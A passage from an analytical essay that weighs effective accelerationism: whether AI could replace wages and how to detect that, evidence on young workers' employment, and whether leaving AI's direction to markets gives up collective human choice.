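History suggests that being needed is not enough to secure a good life, since plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. People can also live well without an employer needing them. Retired people in rich countries mostly do no paid work, yet they have pensions and healthcare because they own savings, they vote, and younger people care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensions depend on a state that still needs working-age citizens, and that no society has tried to support everyone this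 way. That is true, so history does not settle whether a whole population could live well if its work were no longer needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. An effective accelerationist could add that if households lost their wages, they would stop buying, AI companies would lose revenue, and AI progress might stall. This is a problem for scenarios in which most output goes to households, but less so if companies sell mainly to each other, to governments and to the wealthy, as makers of chips and weapons already do.

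### Income without wages

Replacing lost wages could be cheap. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If automation increases output to 1,000 and wages disappear, payments to every household totaling 6% of output would replace them all. Restrepo suggests that a government could either redistribute the gains through a universal income or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Households could also own shares in AI companies, but the people most at risk of losing their jobs usually own very few shares.

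In his manifesto, Andreessen rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would reduce people to "zoo animals" in the care of the government. Yet he also argues that markets produce the wealth that pays for welfare, and that profits and welfare do not conflict. If wages fell as far as Restrepo's model allows, Andreessen would have to drop his objection to a universal income or find another reason to expect that the machine will still benefit people who own no capital.

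The main problem is whether people could keep the payments coming. In *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, a reply to Andreessen, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin compares AI to an oil discovery. A handful of workers can produce most of a country's income, and everyone else can live only by getting a share of it through politics. Many oil states have become corrupt and repressive, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund. The comparison suggests that a society should settle who receives the income from AI while ordinary workers still have bargaining power. Thompson and colleagues also warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then receive even less than Restrepo's model predicts.

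Some people may keep their jobs because customers want a human being. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since few fans would pay to watch a machine run a race it cannot care about. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether parents would insist on a human doctor if a machine could give their sick child much better treatment. Both are convincing about their own examples, since customers pay a doctor mainly for a result but watch an athlete because a person is competing.

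How much work that only people can do could pay depends on the share of income spent on it. In the economy that grows from 100 to 1,000, spending 10% of all income on this work would pay workers 100 in total, compared with the 60 they earned before. Spending 2% would pay them only 20. The jobs available would also depend on who had the money to spend. If a few owners received nearly all the income, much of the work might be household work for them.

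### The evidence from young workers

AI has not yet produced anything like the economy in Restrepo's model. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The first version of the study, from August 2025, put the relative decline for young workers at 13%.

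The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in the less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%, and if it had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed ones would have stayed roughly the same. Young people who did not get a job in software or customer service may also have found one elsewhere.

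According to Fortune (2026), critics disputed the finding as soon as the first version appeared. Besides AI, possible causes include the rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022, excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a 2022 tax change that made it more expensive to employ programmers. The Stanford institute SIEPR reports that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That makes a statistical accident less likely, but the timing fits poorly with the AI explanation, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

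Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly dealt with these objections by controlling for shocks that affect a whole firm. If high interest rates made a company hire fewer people of every kind, this would not create a gap between its programmers and its other staff, but a cutback aimed at new programmers in particular still could. The gap has kept growing even though interest rates began to fall in 2024 and Congress reversed much of the tax change in 2025, which is better evidence that AI plays a role. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much, and Brookings considers research on AI and jobs to be at an early stage.

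Andreessen has continued to predict that AI will create work. In spring 2026, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he called stories about job losses from AI "all fake" and forecast a huge jobs boom, arguing that AI makes each worker much more productive. A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that future programmers would manage thousands of bots. He said programmers who use AI are already working longer hours than ever, because they can get so much done that they hardly want to sleep.

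The longer hours give his forecast some support. They suggest that programmers with AI tools are still the bottleneck, so their time has become more valuable. But Jones and Klenow count leisure, which GDP leaves out, so the programmers' welfare has risen less than their output. Andreessen's other example is less favourable to his case. He compared a human graphic designer, who gets annoyed when a client keeps changing his mind, with a bot that will try again twelve times and never complain to the personnel department. Here the bot replaces the designer, and it appeals to the employer partly because it makes no demands.

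### What would show the link breaking

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of income and the share of output that goes to consumer spending. Other signs would include a wider gap for young workers, a change in where governments get their money, and people having to work longer to pay for necessities.

| Indicator, for the United States | Recent level | Sign that the link is breaking |
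|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | About 60% | A fall to well below 50% while output grows quickly |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | About 70% | A lasting fall as companies buy mostly from each other |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% | A similar gap among experienced workers |
| Share of federal revenue from personal income and payroll taxes | More than 80% | Companies' profits become the main source |
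| Hours at a typical wage needed to pay for food and rent | Varies by region | A steady rise while GDP per person also rises |

Labour's share of income and consumption's share of GDP can both mislead. Some measures of labour's share have already fallen by several percentage points since 2000, before AI could have had much effect, so another small drop would prove little. A fall would also do less harm if most households owned stock in AI companies. Building data centres can reduce consumption's share of GDP for a few years, even if people later benefit from what the data centres do. Spending by a few very rich people could also keep consumption high while most households bought less.

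The most direct test of Andreessen's claim would be how many hours people must work to pay for food and rent. If that number kept falling through ten years of rapid automation, it would be strong evidence that machines can do more of the work without making people poorer. But wages may fall only after machines can do most of a person's tasks, as in Restrepo's model, and by then workers may have lost much of their power to bargain for a share of the gains. Employment among young people can provide an earlier warning, which is why Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks employment by occupation and experience. If the employment gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties while output kept growing, their experience would no longer protect them as it has so far.

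## Whether leaving outcomes to the market gives up human choice

Some critics would object to the techno-capital machine even if it made everyone richer. They say effective accelerationists want people to stop deciding what technology is for and to accept whatever competition produces.

The journalist Ezra Klein made this objection in the New York Times in October 2023. He called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism" and read his manifesto as an attack on anyone who wants technology to serve social goals or to have limits. He also expected the manifesto to backfire, because its contempt for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth.

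In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argued that e/acc presents innovation as a fixed path that people have to accept, and he called it a new form of fascism. That label is hard to defend, because three sentences that Brock quotes from Andreessen's manifesto do not appear in it, and Andreessen lists authoritarianism among his enemies. But Brock's main point does not depend on those quotations. If voters believe that nobody can change the future of technology, they have little reason to debate it.

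Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is much more sympathetic to e/acc. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he also says that "not just magnitude but also direction matters" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). He doubts that companies will find the best directions just by maximizing profit.

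These critics, and others who share their concerns, rely on four arguments:

1. The fact that nature or the market rewards something does not make it good.
2. Markets give more weight to people with more money.
3. People can choose some outcomes only together.
4. Talk of a machine hides the people who make the decisions.

### From what spreads to what is good

Verdon and bayeslord wanted growth partly because they thought it followed the "will of the universe". Andreessen wrote that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution, and in evolution because he believes in life. Philosophers have distrusted this kind of reasoning since David Hume pointed out in 1740 that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be. For example, the fact that smallpox spread successfully for centuries does not imply that doctors were wrong to eradicate it.

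The appeal to physics also gives no reason to prefer building AI to banning it. If matter must organize itself to capture more energy, people cannot break this law, and a ban on AI would be as consistent with it as a new data centre. If people can act against the tendency, they cannot use physics to decide whether they should. Andreessen also wants people to fulfil Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, and Munger asked in response whether this was a human law and, if so, who had passed it and whether people could repeal it.

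An effective accelerationist can give a more practical reason. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon said that when cultures competed fiercely, the ones that promoted growth came to dominate. A society that loves music must survive to enjoy it, so it should keep up with its rivals. This argument is sound within limits, because it starts from something people value. But it supports only as much growth as a society needs to be safe, and it fails if keeping up would mean giving up the music.

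Success in the market is better evidence of value than success in nature, because buyers have reasons for what they buy. A queue outside a bakery suggests that the bread is good, though it doesn't include people who would like the bread but cannot afford it.

### Ten buyers and ten voters

Suppose ten people have 100 to spend between them. Two have 30 each, or 60% of the total, and the other eight have 5 each. An AI company can develop one new product, which would cost 5. The two richer people want a system that manages investments, and the other eight want one that diagnoses common illnesses. Each person would spend a tenth of their money on the product they want and nothing on the other.

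| | Investment system | Diagnosis system |
|---|---|---|
| People who want it | 2 | 8 |
| What each would pay | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total sales | 6 | 4 |
| Profit after development | 1 | −1 |

The company builds the investment system, although the diagnosis system would win a vote by eight to two. The results differ only because wealth is unequal. If all ten people had 10 to spend, the investment system would bring in 2 and the diagnosis system 8, so buying and voting would select the same product.

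But voting can also give a bad result. Suppose all ten have 10 to spend, and the company can make either a drug for a fatal disease that two of them have or a slightly better painkiller for the other eight. The two patients would pay 5 each for the drug, and the others would pay 0.5 each for the painkiller. The drug would bring in 10 and the painkiller 4, so the company would make the drug. If everyone voted selfishly, the painkiller would win by eight to two, because a ballot records which option people prefer but not how strongly. Voters are often less selfish than this, and many democracies pay for treatments for rare diseases.

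Buying can also satisfy both groups. If the investment and diagnosis systems cost only 3 each to develop, the company could sell both at a profit, whereas a vote for a single product would leave two people without what they wanted. Effective accelerationists can therefore answer that a market doesn't abandon human choice, because it consists of millions of people choosing. Someone who buys a phone gets the one she picked, but her vote almost never decides an election, and she has to use it to express her views on AI, taxes and schools all at once.

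Andreessen adds, quoting the artist Andy Warhol, that the richest Americans drink the same Coca-Cola as the poorest. He thinks the same is true of browsers, smartphones and chatbots. This could happen in the example if a general assistant did both jobs fairly well and everyone would spend 7% of their money on it. The assistant would bring in 7, more than the investment system alone, so the company would have a reason to please all ten people. This works when rich and poor want similar things, but not when they want different things and the company can develop only one.

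A government could also change the result without choosing a product. If it redistributed 10 from each of the two richer people equally among the other eight, the two would have 20 each and the eight would have 7.5 each. The diagnosis system would then bring in 6 and the investment system 4. So the second argument is a reason to object to unequal wealth, but not necessarily to markets. Someone who thinks the original distribution was fair may not accept even the objection to unequal wealth.

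The example is too favorable to the market in one respect, because investors still fund most of what AI companies spend and so choose many of the directions those companies take before anyone has bought anything. Investors have to guess what customers will want, but poorer customers have no say in that guess.

### Outcomes that people can choose only together

Munger argues that people adopted cars and social media individually, until even those who would have preferred to do without them had to use them. Once most families drive, shops move to the edge of town and buses lose their passengers. A resident can still refuse to buy a car, but the market gives her no way to choose the town as it was. This need not be the kind of trap that Alexander described, since each driver may be happy with their car.

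Munger concludes that people who want to be free not to use AI in ten years have to act together now. He suggests banning language models from referring to themselves in the first person, partly to prove that such action is possible. An effective accelerationist could object that this takes a choice away from everyone who likes talking to a chatbot that says "I". It does, but leaving the matter to individual buyers may take a choice away from other people, so a society has to decide which options matter most.

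People have often made such decisions. Nielsen mentions restrictions on asbestos and lead, and notes that some of the greatest advances in civilization, such as voting and civil rights, were social ideas rather than technologies. Buterin credits the recovery of the ozone layer, cleaner air and cheap solar panels to people who deliberately worked together, rather than to a techno-capital machine. Klein complains that Andreessen praised nuclear power but ignored how much public policy had done for solar power, wind and batteries.

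Andreessen's career began with a public project. According to the Polish technology site Spider's Web, he earned $6.85 an hour as a student at a government-funded research centre, where he and a colleague wrote the web browser Mosaic. The internet had grown out of a military project, and the physics laboratory CERN had given away the web's basic protocol. An effective accelerationist can fairly reply that competing companies then improved browsers and solar panels much faster than any ministry would have. But in both cases people had chosen a direction together before the companies competed.

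Andreessen's deeper objection is that "together" never means everyone. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he imagined intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who would appoint themselves "Philosopher Kings" and impose their plans through the state. His manifesto attacks experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and never suffer the consequences of their mistakes. This often fairly describes how governments regulate technology. Voters choose a party, the party appoints officials, and the officials write rules that few voters read.

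Buterin shares this fear. Nielsen quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world would give a few people "extreme and opaque power". But Buterin also applies the objection to companies. In 2023 he noted that OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and worried that similar technology could let a board of five people control a whole country. A small number of executives, whom the public did not elect, also decide what the most powerful models will do.

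Vitalik Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend people than to attack them, without giving anyone central control. Yet according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he later proposed legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a way to temporarily reduce the world's computing power by 90–99%. The second proposal would require very powerful collective control, which shows how hard it is to rely on decentralization alone if AI may threaten everyone.

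Collective decisions don't have to come from experts. Before Ireland voted on its abortion law in 2018, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens heard evidence and made recommendations. An assembly on AI would still need someone to choose its questions and witnesses, but it would be much harder to describe as rule by philosopher kings.

### Leaving a seller and leaving a state

Andreessen argues that buyers discipline sellers, because a company that loses its customers has to change or close. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and trying to change things. Exit is often quicker, since a customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another the same day, while a citizen who dislikes a law has to help win an election or emigrate. Workers can also leave, and Verdon encouraged talented engineers who felt stifled in large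 technology companies to quit and start their own companies. He accused people who want to slow AI of convincing others that they have less agency than they do.

Nielsen finds it very hard in practice to avoid Apple, Google and Microsoft entirely, because so much of ordinary life depends on them. He is also puzzled that these companies don't behave like the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even though they know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans. Fear of losing customers may be part of the reason, which would support Andreessen, but laws, employees and journalists also limit what companies can do.

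The freedom to stop using a product does not help people who were never its customers. If a bank uses an AI system to reject a woman's loan application, she had no say in the bank's choice of system. She can try another bank, but she may get the same answer if it bought the same system. A state is harder to leave than a bank, but it gives her a vote and a court where she can challenge the decision.

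Elizabeth Spiers, in a New York Times essay that Open Source Ecology's *Marc Andreessen* reproduces, argues that Andreessen's opposition to authoritarianism is "a matter of choosing the authoritarian". She thinks he would accept rule by a chief executive with the powers of a king. His manifesto does not call for this, and he would say that a chief executive whose customers can leave is nothing like a king. That answer is persuasive if the company sells shoes, but less so if every bank and hospital uses its AI system, because they would find it harder to leave.

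### Who made the decision

When a company replaces its staff with machines, its directors may say that the market forced them to, and sometimes they are right. A café that makes a profit of 2% on its sales may have to install an ordering machine or close. But a software company that makes 40% could keep its staff and accept 35%. If it replaces them, its directors have chosen the higher profit, even if they describe the decision as a necessity. Investors might replace directors who chose otherwise, but the investors would be making a choice too.

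Nielsen sees a similar evasion among people who build very powerful AI because China might otherwise do it first. In his view, they have already given up a lot of agency to something larger than any human being. The fear of China may still be a good reason to build it, but they decided to act on that fear.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White argues that e/acc is a thin layer of philosophy over the technology industry's usual greed. She writes that it can justify almost any course of action and that it suits people who profit from AI. A belief can suit the person who holds it and still be true, as when a vaccine manufacturer says that vaccines save lives. But there is good reason to be suspicious when investors attribute decisions that made them rich to the techno-capital machine.

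Andreessen claims that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He also writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If he blames regulators for deaths that follow from stopping a product, then to be consistent he must blame developers, rather than the techno-capital machine, for deaths that follow from releasing one.

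Andreessen's claim that people are masters of technology contradicts Amjad's remark in the 2023 conversation that "maybe it's not our place to tell it where it goes", though Amjad was summarizing Land and did not necessarily agree with him. If people are masters of technology, they can direct it, and Andreessen has to explain why they should not do so through a government. His reasons are that planners know too little and that officials abuse power. Both concern how well governments direct technology, so they allow a government to direct it where it knows enough and voters can hold it to account.

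Andreessen accepts that machines take some choices away, but he thinks the freedom that comes from material abundance more than makes up for this. For example, a navigation app chooses a driver's route, but she gets home sooner and has a free evening. Many people would make that trade. But abundance does not necessarily give people a say in which options exist. A restaurant with a long menu offers more dishes than a small cooking club, but the club's members decide together what to cook.

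### Political spending as steering

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and Andreessen's later political spending makes the denial harder to believe. In September 2026, Spider's Web, citing the New York Times, reported that his firm and its two founders were together the largest publicly known donor of the current American election cycle. They had given more than $115 million, compared with just under $103 million from George Soros and $85 million from Elon Musk.

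Spider's Web also cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call Andreessen's firm before doing anything that affects AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposed rules, but the White House denies this. Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council, a Pentagon advisory body and a working group of the Federal Reserve.

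Spending money to influence AI law is an attempt to steer AI, since the law affects how fast it develops and under what rules. Andreessen could answer that removing an obstacle is different from choosing a direction, just as someone who campaigns to reopen a road does not decide where the drivers go. This is a good defence of a campaign against a licensing rule that would do nothing for safety. It doesn't cover every AI law, because some questions have no neutral answer. If an AI system injures a bystander, either the developer pays or the bystander bears the cost. A law that protects developers from such claims makes risky products more profitable, which influences what they build.

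He could also say that he is acting in self-defence. As long as governments have power over AI and other donors try to influence them, even someone who wants that power to shrink has to take part in politics. He can do so without hypocrisy, just as someone can pay a lobbyist to argue for less lobbying. But this defence means giving up the claim that nobody can steer the machine, since hardly anyone would spend $115 million to influence decisions that made no difference.

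A third answer is that voters still have the final say. But in the example of the ten people, the two rich ones need only four more votes to win six to four. If their money helps persuade those four, through advertising for instance, voting starts to resemble buying. If the lobbyist really could veto rules, the firm would have the kind of unelected influence that Andreessen condemns in experts. He might say that investors, unlike experts, lose money when they are wrong, but the people harmed by a bad decision about AI could lose much more.

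Verdon's argument for variance also applies to collective decisions by governments. He praised American states for trying different policies during the pandemic, so by the same reasoning he should welcome different AI laws in different states. Andreessen's firm has instead argued for national rules that would override many state laws. It has a practical reason, since a small start-up can hardly afford to follow fifty sets of rules, but national rules would leave people with fewer policies to compare.

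### What facts could settle

Researchers could measure how much unequal wealth affects the direction of AI by giving a random sample of people equal sums to divide among proposed AI projects, then comparing their choices with what investors fund. If the two were similar, the second argument would be much weaker. Members of a citizens' assembly could also divide the money individually, then discuss the same projects and choose among them as a group. If the group's choices differed from the individual ones, this would suggest that people prefer some outcomes when they decide together.

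Economists can also help test the replies by studying how many customers leave when a company worsens its terms, and political scientists can study whether AI laws follow the opinions of voters or of donors. These studies wouldn't settle how much it matters to have a say. Suppose markets and democratic decisions led to the same technologies and made people equally rich. Andreessen would presumably see nothing wrong with leaving everything to the market. Brock would object, because he thinks changes on this scale require people's consent. Verdon might ask why human consent should matter so much if other kinds of minds will carry intelligence further.

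Even people who agree on these values may disagree about what to do. Someone who cares most about having a say could prefer the market if she found that companies responded to her complaints and her government did not.
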